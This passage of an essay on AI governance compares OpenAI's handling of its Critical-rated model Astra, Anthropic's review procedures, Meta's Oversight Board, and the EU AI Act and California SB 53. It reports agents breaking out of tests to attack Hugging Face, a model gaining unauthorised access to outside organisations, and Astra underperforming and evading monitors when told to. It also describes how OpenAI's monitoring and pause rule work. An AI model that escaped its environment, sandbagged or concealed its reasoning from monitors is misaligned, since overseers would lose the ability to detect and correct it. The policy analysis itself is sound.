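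It is harder to say whether OpenAI kept to its framework. The 2025 text required the company to halt development of a Critical model until it had worked out the safeguards. OpenAI continued some training and testing of Astra throughout August under stricter controls. It can reply that it had said only that Astra might be Critical. On 1 September it classified Astra as Critical and announced the same day that the safeguards were good enough. On the public record, therefore, the halt never applied to a model that OpenAI had classified as Critical. The same people decided when the model crossed the threshold and when the safeguards were ready, so they could make both decisions at once.

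Not For Private Gain criticizes OpenAI for improvising the safeguards "at the moment of need". That is fair, but improvising also had advantages. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on frontier training runs and on models in internal use, which it considered riskiest. The agents that broke out were running in tests outside that coverage. Safeguards written in April 2025 might well have had the same gap.

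The new rules are also more exact than anyone could have written in advance. Software now inspects a model's internal activity at every step and passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of whatever it monitors.

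The 30-minute rule specifies what happens when nobody is sure, and OpenAI could have written a similar rule for the Critical threshold a year earlier. Without knowing how Astra would work, it could have decided that a finding of "cannot rule out" would stop all development the same day, or that the nonprofit's committee would have to approve a restart. In its four announcements about Astra between 7 August and 3 September, OpenAI did not mention what the Safety Advisory Group had recommended or whether the committee had consented.

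OpenAI published the promised revision in parts. On 28 September it released initial guidelines for safety cases during training, and in November it set out its protections for each stage. During research it contains models in isolated environments. Before and during internal use it tests how they behave and monitors them closely, and after release it guards against both misuse and harmful behaviour by the models themselves. These documents fill much of the gap in the 2025 framework, but the first appeared more than three weeks after Astra went on sale.

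### How good the case for Astra was

When a company replaces fixed safeguards with a judgement that risks are "sufficiently minimized", the decision depends on the evidence and on who weighs it. OpenAI published a good deal of evidence. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Other software then screens what gets past the model, so fewer jailbreaks should succeed than these refusal rates suggest.

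OpenAI also recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face attack. It gave each model very hard or impossible hacking tasks and left the surrounding security systems open to attack as bait. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, Sol went after them in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Models of this kind write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors read it. Astra has more control than Sol over what it writes and is less likely to include anything incriminating. It could underperform undetected when testers told it to, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI stresses that these findings come mostly from tests in which it instructed the model to avoid detection, and that Astra breaks security rules less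 often than Sol.

Reasonable people could disagree about whether to accept this case. Astra appears better behaved, and its protections have several layers. But one of the main layers works less well on Astra than on the previous model, and good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence when a model can conceal its reasoning. The framework has no rule for weighing these findings against each other, so OpenAI's leadership had to use its own judgment, and it accepted the case.

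### When a strong argument constrains anyone

Anthropic now asks for "a strong argument" instead of listing controls, which it considers too rigid for future models. Kaplow's comparison of rules and standards supports the change, because standards suit decisions that are infrequent and differ from one another, and a developer releases only a few major models a year, each unlike the last. But an independent judge applies a legal standard, while under both companies' policies the executives who want to release a model also decide whether the argument for releasing it is strong enough.

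The model built by Larkfield, the hypothetical company, succeeded in 9 of 40 simulated break-ins, and the limit was 4. Under a fixed limit, the model fails. Under a strong-argument standard, management could argue that seven of the nine break-ins worked only against outdated software that few companies still use, which leaves two. If that is true, the fixed limit would have delayed a safe product. But management may also have settled on this argument because it was looking for a reason to pass the model. An outside expert would have more reason than management to ask how many hospitals still run the old software.

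Anthropic writes that developers may differ greatly over what counts as good risk assessment, and that the best solution is for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate, probably under national regulation. It also recommends that developers of the most powerful models prevent even their chief executives from getting around the rules on how those models are used. Under Anthropic's own policy, however, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on most reports.

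The officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves development and release decisions, and receives reports of possible breaches, roles that a separation of powers would keep apart. Anthropic has partly allowed for this. Employees can report anonymously, and they can choose to report to an executive who does not answer to the officer. A complaint about the officer must be able to reach a member of the board. The company also promises not to use contracts to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public.

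At least 200 Anthropic employees receive each Risk Report without redactions. They can't veto a decision, but some of them can tell when a test result is misleading, and it is hard to get a bad argument past so many readers. Until July, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to the full text. Anthropic narrowed the group because the company was growing and some of the information was very sensitive. The rest of those staff now see a version with as few redactions as possible.

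Outside reviewers are freer to disagree because they can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff, and they may publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential details. But Anthropic has to commission a review only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits information that an outside researcher would need to assess the risk. The reviewer is meant to stand in for the public when the public can't see the evidence. For other reports, a review is optional unless the trust requests one.

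The timetable also limits what a reviewer can achieve. Anthropic sends reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks for comments within 30 days, so their comments may arrive 37 days after the directors receive the report. The two executives have normally decided by then. Anthropic hopes to have reviewers comment before the board reviews the report, and may later require this. That would help most with reports that need the board's consent, because the directors could refuse consent after reading the reviewers' objections. For other reports, the change would have the same effect only if reviewers commented before the executives decided.

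*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives developers points for having risk owners, committees and protocols. These are worth having, because without them nobody can be held responsible. But a company could have all of them and still be the only judge of its own safety argument, so counting them can't show how much they constrain the company.

Anthropic and OpenAI both acted on dangers they could not confirm, Anthropic by applying ASL-3 safeguards and OpenAI by pausing work on Astra. In those cases, procedure made up for missing detail by requiring action when there was doubt about a model. Neither company had to persuade an outsider before it went ahead again. About once a year, Anthropic will pay a third party to check whether it has followed its main procedures. The reviewer can confirm that the right officers approved a Risk Report, but is not asked to judge whether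 the report should have convinced them.

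## Standing review bodies at Meta and Google

At OpenAI and Anthropic, executives mostly judge their own arguments for releasing a model. At Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, an outside Oversight Board ("the Board") can order the company to restore a post it deleted or delete one it allowed. The Board doesn't review AI models, but it is the fullest example of a technology company turning broad values into a working review body. Google also tried an outside council, on AI, but it lasted little more than a week.

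### Values, charter, bylaws and trust

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, once said that the company should not make so many important decisions about free expression and safety alone, as Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta’s new hate speech policies* recalls. In September 2019 the company, then called Facebook, published a charter for the Board and left most of the procedure to bylaws that it was still writing. The rules now have four layers:

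| Layer | What it settles | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's values and content policies | What people may post | Meta |
| Charter | The Board's powers, its size (11 to 40 members) and which rulings bind Meta | Meta, a majority of the Board and a majority of the individual trustees, all agreeing |
| Bylaws | Panels, timetables and what Meta must disclose | Meta, the Board or the trustees, depending on the article |
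| Past rulings | How the policies apply to particular kinds of post | Later panels |

Meta's values leave a lot open. According to the Oversight Board's charter (2023), free expression is "paramount", but Meta must balance it against authenticity, safety, privacy and dignity. The Board checks whether Meta's decisions fit its values and policies, and pays particular attention to human rights norms that protect free expression.

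Facebook's *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019) promised that the Board alone would eventually be able to change the bylaws. Under the Oversight Board's bylaws (2025), however, its members cannot change the procedure for reviewing cases without Meta's consent. Meta can amend the articles on its own duties and on users' appeals after consulting the Board and getting the trustees' agreement, which they may not unreasonably withhold. If a change to Meta's duties would remove one of the Board's powers, two-thirds of the Board's members must also agree, so the Board can protect its existing powers more easily than it can improve its procedures.

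Meta funds the Oversight Board through a trust, which Facebook's *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (2019) announced three months after the charter. It is a purpose trust under Delaware law, like Anthropic's, and Meta cannot take back what it has paid in. The trust funds a separate company that pays the Board's members and employs its staff. Meta appoints the trustees, who approve the budget and formally appoint the members the Board has chosen. The trustees may remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for a ruling, so a member can vote against Meta without risking their seat or salary.

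### From appeal to ruling

A user who loses an appeal to Meta has 15 days to appeal to the Board, and Meta can also refer cases. A committee of Board members chooses the cases, favouring those most likely to guide later decisions. Staff then assign each standard case to five members, chosen at random as far as possible, with at least one from the region the post mainly affects.

Meta gives the Board's panel the post, its history and the reasons for the company's decision. The panel can ask for more information, but Meta may refuse if it thinks the panel does not reasonably need it, or for legal, privacy or safety reasons. Panel members may consult outside experts, and none may abstain. The whole Board reads the draft ruling, and a majority of its members can send the case to a new panel.

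The committee has up to 90 days to select a case, and the Board aims to decide it within another 90. Meta then has seven days to comply. A user who appeals on 1 March might wait until 4 September, even if everyone keeps to the timetable. Meta decides what happens to the post in the meantime. In urgent cases the Board's co-chairs can accept an expedited review, which takes at most 30 days and does not require a vote of the full Board.

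The Oversight Board's ruling on a post, such as an order to restore it, binds Meta unless complying could break the law. Meta must also look for identical posts in a similar context, and it acts on them if it judges that it has the technical and operational capacity. The Board can also make recommendations, such as changing the rule under which Meta deleted a post, and issue policy advisory opinions, which answer broader questions from Meta. Neither is binding, but Meta must respond to them publicly within 60 days.

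*The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, a law review article, argues that the Board's "binding" rulings technically bind no one and that the Board exists at Meta's whim. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, point out that a company can make an outside body's decisions enforceable by contract, but the worst legal consequence of ignoring them would be liability for breach. Meta's contract is with the trust's company, which depends on Meta for its income, and a user who wants a post restored is not a party to it.

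### How cases give the values meaning

"Safety" and "free expression" can each seem to settle a dispute, but in opposite directions. In a 2023 case, Meta had removed a post with a protest slogan that literally means "death to" Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Meta's Oversight Board restored the post because Iranians often use the phrase to mean "down with". The Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* reports that in 2026 it ordered the removal of an AI-generated video of a British local politician, which Meta had left up, because the video was hate speech against refugees.

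Under the charter, later panels should treat such rulings as "highly persuasive" when the facts are similar. The values therefore become more specific with each case, as a legal standard does. This suits speech because the same slogans and disputes recur, so a single ruling can guide moderators on thousands of posts.

The Board's advice sometimes has wider effects than its rulings. Turner (2026) reports in Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that the company followed the Board's guidance on telling users when it had removed their posts after a government complaint. Over a year, notification rates rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram.

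Other advice has had less effect. After Brazil's 2022 election, the Oversight Board asked Meta to publish measures of how successful its election work is. In October 2026 the Board complained that Meta still had not published any, after the company had mistakenly restricted the advertising accounts of Brazil's president and taken down an American protest group's account before the midterm elections (Oversight Board, 2026). Bell (2026) reports that a month earlier the Board had called Meta's rules on deepfakes "consistently and fundamentally inadequate".

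### Compliance and money in 2026

The Oversight Board had 20 members in July 2026 (Oversight Board, 2026). It has issued more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026). By the Board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part.

That figure includes recommendations adopted only in part, and the part adopted may be the easy one. A counter on the Oversight Board's home page showed only 60% of recommendations as implemented or in progress. The two figures may be consistent, because the counter covered an older total of about 250 recommendations and a company can accept a change long before making it.

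Critics complain that the Board is slow and hears a tiny fraction of the millions of appeals it receives, according to Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet*. Meta has given the Board more than $280 million, or about $1.4 million for each of 200 decisions, although the money also pays for policy work and some of it may be unspent.

Meta's support for the Oversight Board has weakened. In 2024 Meta committed at least $30 million a year for three years. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that the company had cut the Board's funding significantly, planned further cuts for 2027 and 2028, and might stop paying after that. Meta was also referring fewer cases. In May 2026 the Board's co-chair announced a funding "top-up" to keep it running through 2028 (Carozza, *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*).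 Reuters put the sum at $13 million.

An irrevocable trust stops a company from punishing a ruling by taking its money back, but it doesn't oblige the company to make another grant. If Meta does nothing, the Board eventually runs out of money, which gives Meta the stronger position in any negotiation over the Board's future.

Meta also controls the rules that the Board interprets. In January 2025 it ended fact-checking in the United States and loosened its hate speech policy without consulting the Board. The A.V. Club's *Meta's Oversight Board sounds pretty blindsided by Zuckerberg's fact-check ending decree* quotes the Board's complaint that Meta had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure". Under the charter, Meta may ask the Board for advice on its policies but does not have to.

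Still, Meta has expanded the Board's reach by letting it review the disabling of whole accounts. The Board's first ruling on the subject, in June 2026, raised "due process concerns", according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026).

### Google's council and its AI Principles

Google published its AI Principles in 2018. They set general aims, such as being "socially beneficial", and listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. In March 2019 the company announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, an outside body to advise on hard questions under the principles. Its eight members were to meet four times a year and publish a summary of their discussions.

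Employees petitioned Google to remove two council members whose views they found objectionable. A third member, Alessandro Acquisti, publicly withdrew in protest at how Google had set up the council. Google then dissolved the council before it had done any work.

Google appointed the council's members but gave them no decisions to make. It did not have to bring them projects, wait for their advice or explain why it had rejected that advice. The council therefore had little to justify it besides its members' reputations, and a dispute about two members was enough to end it. Meta took longer to appoint members. It chose the first co-chairs, then worked with them to choose the rest. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a special committee should often make the first appointments, because a mistake at that stage can destroy the whole body.

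The AI Principles had a different gap, because Google had not said who outside the company, if anyone, had to agree before it changed them. In February 2025 it removed the list of applications it would not pursue. The new text calls for human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. A fairly exact prohibition on weapons thus became a general standard that Google itself applies, which reverses the usual move from general principles to specific rules. Google didn't have to persuade anyone else before dropping the prohibition, though there may be good reasons for a company to work on national defence, and Google argued that democracies should lead in AI. A purely advisory council could have objected in public but could not have stopped the change.

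### Five choices for an AI ethics board

Schuett and colleagues divide the design of an ethics board into five choices. Meta and Google made very different ones:

| Choice | Meta's Oversight Board | Google's 2019 council |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibilities | Rules on posts and advises on policy | Advise on difficult uses of AI |
| Legal structure | A trust and a separate company | An advisory group that Google could dissolve |
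| Membership | The Board selects new members, and trustees appoint them | Google chose all eight |
| Decision-making | Majority vote, with binding rulings on posts | Discussion, with no binding decisions |
| Resources | Its own staff, and grants that Meta cannot take back | Four planned meetings a year |

An AI developer's ethics board could advise the directors, oversee releases and research publications, and help assess risks. It could also review how the company manages risk, interpret the company's principles, or receive reports from whistleblowers. These jobs need different people, because someone who can say whether a model violates a principle of fairness may be unable to judge a test for biological weapons.

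The choice of legal structure involves a trade-off between independence and information. Employees on an internal board know whom to ask and how the company works, but managers can disband the board and may hold back the careers of members who oppose them. Outsiders are freer to object but depend more on what the company tells them. Management can mislead them without lying, for instance by burying an important result in a long document. Schuett and colleagues suggest combining several sources of information, including trusted employees and outside auditors.

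Rules that seem minor can decide whether a review body works at all. If the quorum is too high, members may be unable to act, and if they can meet only when the company asks, they can't respond to an emergency. Funding the body several years in advance gives the company less leverage over each decision. How much time members have for the work also matters, as it does for Anthropic's trustees.

An advisory body has few ways to respond when the company ignores its advice. Axon, which makes police equipment, had an 11-person ethics board. Nine members resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for taser-carrying drones in schools without first consulting them, according to Schuett and colleagues. A mass resignation can embarrass a company, but it also removes the people who were supposed to oversee it.

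Schuett and colleagues see an ethics board as one more layer of defence, but warn that it could increase risk because engineers who expect the board to catch mistakes may check less carefully themselves.

### A second board under German-style company law

Companies would have to adopt any of those designs voluntarily. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a note in the Brooklyn Law Review, Carter (2026) argues that voluntary arrangements, including Anthropic's trust, cannot withstand the commercial pressure of AI development. Carter proposes a new kind of company under Delaware law, the Artificial Intelligence Corporation, with one board for management and another for technical oversight. A model would have to pass "gates" during development, and the duties would be set in statute.

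The model is the German stock corporation, in which a management board runs the business and a supervisory board appoints the managers, monitors them and can dismiss them for good cause. Nobody may sit on both boards. Certain transactions need the supervisory board's consent, and if it refuses, the managers can ask the shareholders to override the refusal by three-quarters of the votes cast.

This would separate powers more clearly than at OpenAI, where most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board. Gates during development would also catch dangers that appear before release. But in German companies, shareholders elect the supervisory board, except for seats reserved for employees at larger companies. If investors elected the technical board as well, people who profit from a release would choose those who could block it. Who appoints the board's members and who may override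 them would therefore matter more than the number of boards.

Delaware also can't impose such a law on every developer, because American companies can choose which state to incorporate in. A developer that disliked the gates could reincorporate elsewhere unless other states or Congress passed similar rules.

### The case for copying the Oversight Board

Yoshino and Lemos, both members of the Board, argue that AI companies should set up similar bodies. They write that legislation is necessary but slow, and that much of the problem is the same, since private companies hold great power over the public and someone has to limit it. They want a body that can bind the company, choose its own members and rely on funding that nobody can withdraw. Its members would come from many parts of the world and serve fixed terms. It would apply standards that the company can't change for convenience, such as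 human rights law, and would publish its reasons.

They point out that Anthropic's trust works almost entirely out of public view. If a body had to explain its decisions publicly, outsiders could judge whether it was doing its job. After 20 published rulings on what counts as an adequate safeguard, a developer would also find it harder to invent a looser meaning for the twenty-first model.

*Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026) is the Oversight Board's open letter to AI developers. The Board's members have a stake in its argument, since the Board is looking for work beyond Meta. According to Engadget, some developers have privately shown interest, but the Board needs Meta's consent to change its governing documents and has not received it. Meta's officials have briefed Board members on confidential systems for years, and Meta now competes with the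 companies the Board would advise. A single body serving several developers would gain experience faster, but it would need strict rules to keep one client's secrets from another.

A more basic objection is that the Board usually reviews decisions after they have taken effect. Meta can restore a post it wrongly deleted, although a political post restored after polling day has lost most of its value. A developer that wrongly releases a model may be able to withdraw it, but it can't recall copies of the weights once it has published them, and it can't undo an attack that somebody has already carried out with the model. Such an attack could threaten thousands of lives, which a wrongly deleted post rarely does.

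The Oversight Board's sampling method would also work poorly for AI models. The Board can leave almost all appeals unheard because its rulings on a few posts guide how others are treated. A reviewer of models can't rely on examining one release in a hundred, because one of the other 99 might be dangerous.

Speed is also a problem. Suppose a developer faces one important safety decision a week and each takes 90 days to review. About 13 cases would be open at any time, and with panels of five, each of 20 members would have to sit on three or four panels at once. At the expedited limit of 30 days, four or five cases would be open, and each member would sit on little more than one panel on average. That workload is manageable, but a month is a long wait when new decisions come up every week.

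Even the expedited procedure would be a problem for Larkfield, the hypothetical developer with a release due on day 10. If the review began when the test results arrived on day 0, the ruling might not come until day 30. If Larkfield were free to act in the meantime, as Meta is, customers would use the model for 20 days before the ruling. If it had to hold the release until then, the delay would cost $60 million, nearly twice the $33 million cost of waiting for the engineers' repair.

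Supporters can answer by starting the review earlier. Yoshino and Lemos themselves call for accountability before a catastrophe, and overseeing releases is among the responsibilities that Schuett and colleagues list. There is a precedent at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, where an internal review committee played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Larkfield's reviewers could start work while the model was still in training, follow the test results as they came in, and use only the last five days to decide. The default would also have to change so that a model stayed unreleased until they approved it.

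The reviewers could approve general rules for routine updates and hear only the weekly decisions that crossed a set threshold, with two or three members on call for emergencies. Someone outside the product team would have to classify the updates. Like OpenAI's committee, the reviewers would need technical staff and full access to test results.

Other decisions by AI companies suit the Oversight Board's existing procedure much better. Users may want to appeal when a company closes their account or its chatbot refuses to discuss a politician. Such disputes are numerous and similar, and the company can usually correct a mistake. They are also close to the Board's expertise in free speech. The Board's July 2026 report examined whether AI models stifle political speech. It could take 90 days to rule on that subject without leaving a dangerous model on the market.

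## Laws that make developers write their own safety rules

Meta set up its Oversight Board voluntarily, and AI developers don't have to copy it, but the largest must now comply with the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. Both laws require them to deal with severe risks but leave most of the details to others, including the developers themselves. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 also left its details to be decided later, but the government has kept them secret.

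### From the AI Act to a company's own document

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Among other things, it regulates general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, and puts extra duties on providers of the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act describes systemic risk only broadly, as harm that could spread at scale to public health, safety or fundamental rights, for example, and it sets no test that a model has to pass.

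A Code of Practice fills in part of this. Independent experts finished drafting it in July 2025 after consulting developers, academics and civil society groups. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* A provider may refuse to sign, but it must then show another adequate way of complying.

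The legislators also allowed the European Commission to write common rules itself if no adequate code existed by 2 August 2025. This gave developers who disliked that prospect a reason to help finish the Code. The experts completed it about ten weeks after the Act's target date, but before the Commission could step in.

The Code requires every signatory to examine four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over a model. Each signatory must write its own safety and security framework, define levels of danger by what a model can do, and report to the Commission on each model it puts on the market. The signatory sets most of the levels itself and decides how much risk is acceptable.

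The rules become more specific from the Act to the Code to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, and the people writing them work closer to the model. The Act requires OpenAI to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Code adds that these include attacks on computer systems. The *Frontier Governance Framework* then sets out three tiers for such attacks, the highest of which closely matches the Critical level that Astra reached.

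Some gaps in the Act are harder to justify as questions left to experts. Providers must report serious incidents, but the Act defines "serious incident" only for AI systems (models set up for particular uses), not for the models themselves. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the reporting duty depends on this term. The Code supplies deadlines and a working definition, but its drafters had to decide which incidents the law requires providers to report.

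### The first months of EU enforcement

The duties began on 2 August 2025. Soares (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office, which supervises the providers, could investigate, order corrections and impose fines only from a year later, 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and access to a model for evaluation. The highest fine is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is more, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication. The percentage sets the limit only for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

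During the first year, the AI Office received information from providers and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues about their risk assessments. The European Commission describes these talks as its "first tool of choice" and wrote that in one important way "nothing changes in August". This approach suits a regulator that still has a lot to learn from the companies, but it lets outsiders see little of how the AI Office interprets the Code.

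The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Act was "fully enforced". He added that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

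In October, Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen disclosed that the EU's AI Office had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The requests concerned OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and a case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this the first test of the rules. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report, says the AI Office sent the requests only after it found the documents volunteered by the companies insufficient.

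Bot Mutiny adds that legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents. One likely difficulty is that the Act mainly regulates models that a provider puts on the EU market, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental versions. If the Act does not apply, the AI Office can still recall a model that OpenAI sells in Europe but may have little authority over the tests in which the summer's worst incident occurred.

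*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was still questioning the two companies, and civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement. Some of the Act's institutions are also new. Its Advisory Forum, which brings together companies and civil society, adopted its rules of procedure on 16 November 2026, more than two years after the Act entered into force.

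### What California requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must write, publish and comply with a safety framework.

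The framework must explain how the developer handles catastrophic risks. These are risks that one incident involving its models could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The law lists the subjects to cover, among them:

- how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and tests for them
- what safeguards it applies, and how it reviews them before a release or extensive internal use
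- how it uses outside assessors
- how it protects models from theft
- who inside the company makes sure that staff follow the framework
- how it responds to serious incidents

SB 53 requires a developer's framework to address each subject but seldom dictates what it must say. For instance, a developer must describe its thresholds but may choose where to set them. It may also change the framework at any time, but must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

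The rules for reporting incidents are more specific. A developer must generally report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Developers must also avoid misleading statements about their risks or whether they follow their frameworks.

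Only California's attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, has an annual turnover of $1.1 billion and has promised in its framework to hold back any model that succeeds in more than 4 of 40 simulated break-ins. Its new model succeeded in 9. Delaying the release until the model is repaired would cost $33 million, while releasing it on time would break one promise and bring a penalty of at most $1 million in California. The maximum penalty under the AI Act would be 3% of turnover, also $33 million. A lawsuit would hurt Larkfield in other ways, and a court might count more than one violation. But California's penalty alone gives a large company little reason to wait.

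The two laws differ more deeply in what counts as compliance. The AI Act requires providers to reduce systemic risk, and the AI Office can demand further safeguards even from a provider that has fully followed its own framework. In California, a developer that writes a weak framework and follows it has met the central requirement.

### One company, two safety policies

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework, which is both its official framework under SB 53 and a public summary of the fuller document that the EU Code requires. OpenAI also kept its voluntary Preparedness Framework. Not For Private Gain calls the new framework a "watered-down version" of the old one. Several differences between the two support that description, but others don't.

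| Subject | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (for the two laws) |
|---|---|---|
| A model at the highest danger level | Development halts until safeguards are ready | No release while the remaining risk is unacceptable, and no explicit halt to development |
| Outside experts | OpenAI works with them to test models and safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
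| Safety Advisory Group | Judges threats, thresholds and safeguards | Its recommendations inform the written case for accepting a risk |
| Models in internal use | Covered | Covered "in some cases" |
| Harmful manipulation | Not among the risks it tracks | Covered, but without thresholds so far |
| Company structure | Predates the 2025 restructuring | Names the nonprofit's safety committee and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary |

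The first four rows support the critics. In the last two, the laws appear to have made OpenAI write down more than it had before. In the new document, OpenAI also commits to checking at least once every 12 months whether the document is still adequate, and to presenting material changes to the nonprofit's committee.

OpenAI says the two documents have different purposes. It uses the Preparedness Framework to manage the most serious risks, including where its practices go beyond the law, and to advance the science of managing them. That framework may therefore define catastrophic risk differently, and it applies regardless of how much computing power went into a model. The newer document applies the relevant parts of the framework to "specific regulatory obligations" (OpenAI, 2026). A company that must answer to two regulators has good reason to use their definitions, and nothing in the new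 document cancels the old commitments.

SB 53 lets the state penalize a developer for breaking commitments in the framework it designates under the law. Suppose a company releases 20 models and major updates in a year and promises outside testing for each. If it skips three tests, it risks $3 million in penalties. If its framework says only that it "may" seek outside testing, it can skip all 20 and owe nothing. Because the law penalizes broken promises but doesn't reward ambitious ones, a careful lawyer will advise the company to promise less than it plans to do.

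OpenAI could still face legal claims over its voluntary policy. If it told the public that it followed the Preparedness Framework while ignoring it, the attorney general could argue that the statement was misleading. OpenAI's legal framework also refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how the company decides on releases, so that appendix might become part of a dispute. Both arguments would be harder to win than a case about a plain promise in the legal framework.

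### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute under SB 53 began before OpenAI had separated its legal commitments from its voluntary ones. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it rated High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own rules and therefore the new law.

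The Midas Project pointed to safeguards that the framework required for models with High cyber capability. These were meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it could do. The group saw no sign that OpenAI had put the safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only if High cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had tested the model for this ability, and its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had concluded that the model lacked it. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the model's safety report.

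Critics rejected both parts of this answer. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project said OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks alone. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes.

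The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In September, Not For Private Gain still described the violation as something "some have claimed". There is therefore no public ruling on what the sentence in OpenAI's framework meant or how a court should read such sentences.

When a company's safety rule is unclear, the best evidence of what it was meant to require is held by the company accused of breaking it. With an unclear statute, a court can ask what the legislators intended. Courts often interpret ambiguous wording in a contract against the party that drafted it, and California could apply the same principle to the safety frameworks that companies write. Companies would then have a reason to write clearly, but also a further reason to write as little as possible.

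Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. A developer only has to adopt a plan of its choice, be honest about it, and change the plan before departing from it. The complaint has merit on the last point even if OpenAI's reading was right, because OpenAI could have clarified the sentence in the framework before it released the model.

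### OpenAI asks for stricter rules

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. On 21 August 2026, a month after it disclosed the Hugging Face attack, it asked California to strengthen the law. It wanted the state to require developers to monitor new models during training and testing, and to look for serious incidents such as a model breaking into computer systems. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

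OpenAI's legal framework mostly covers models it has released. A duty to monitor training would fill a gap by extending the law to the stage where the company's own failures occurred.

Darren Kimura, who runs AI Squared, a company that sells AI control systems, gave Quiroz-Gutierrez a less flattering explanation, that costly safety rules could become a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors. OpenAI had made much the same argument to Newsom a year earlier, warning that early-stage teams often cannot absorb compliance costs as large firms can. Kimura said the rules might still be necessary even if they help OpenAI. The objection is also weaker while the main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, although lawmakers could later extend them to smaller firms.

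OpenAI could have added a promise to monitor every training run to its Frontier Governance Framework, and SB 53 would have made that promise enforceable without a new law. But the promise would have bound only OpenAI, which would have paid for the monitoring while its rivals did not have to. Because SB 53 lets developers write their own rules, it works poorly for safeguards that companies will adopt only if their rivals do too. A legislature can require those safeguards of every company at once.

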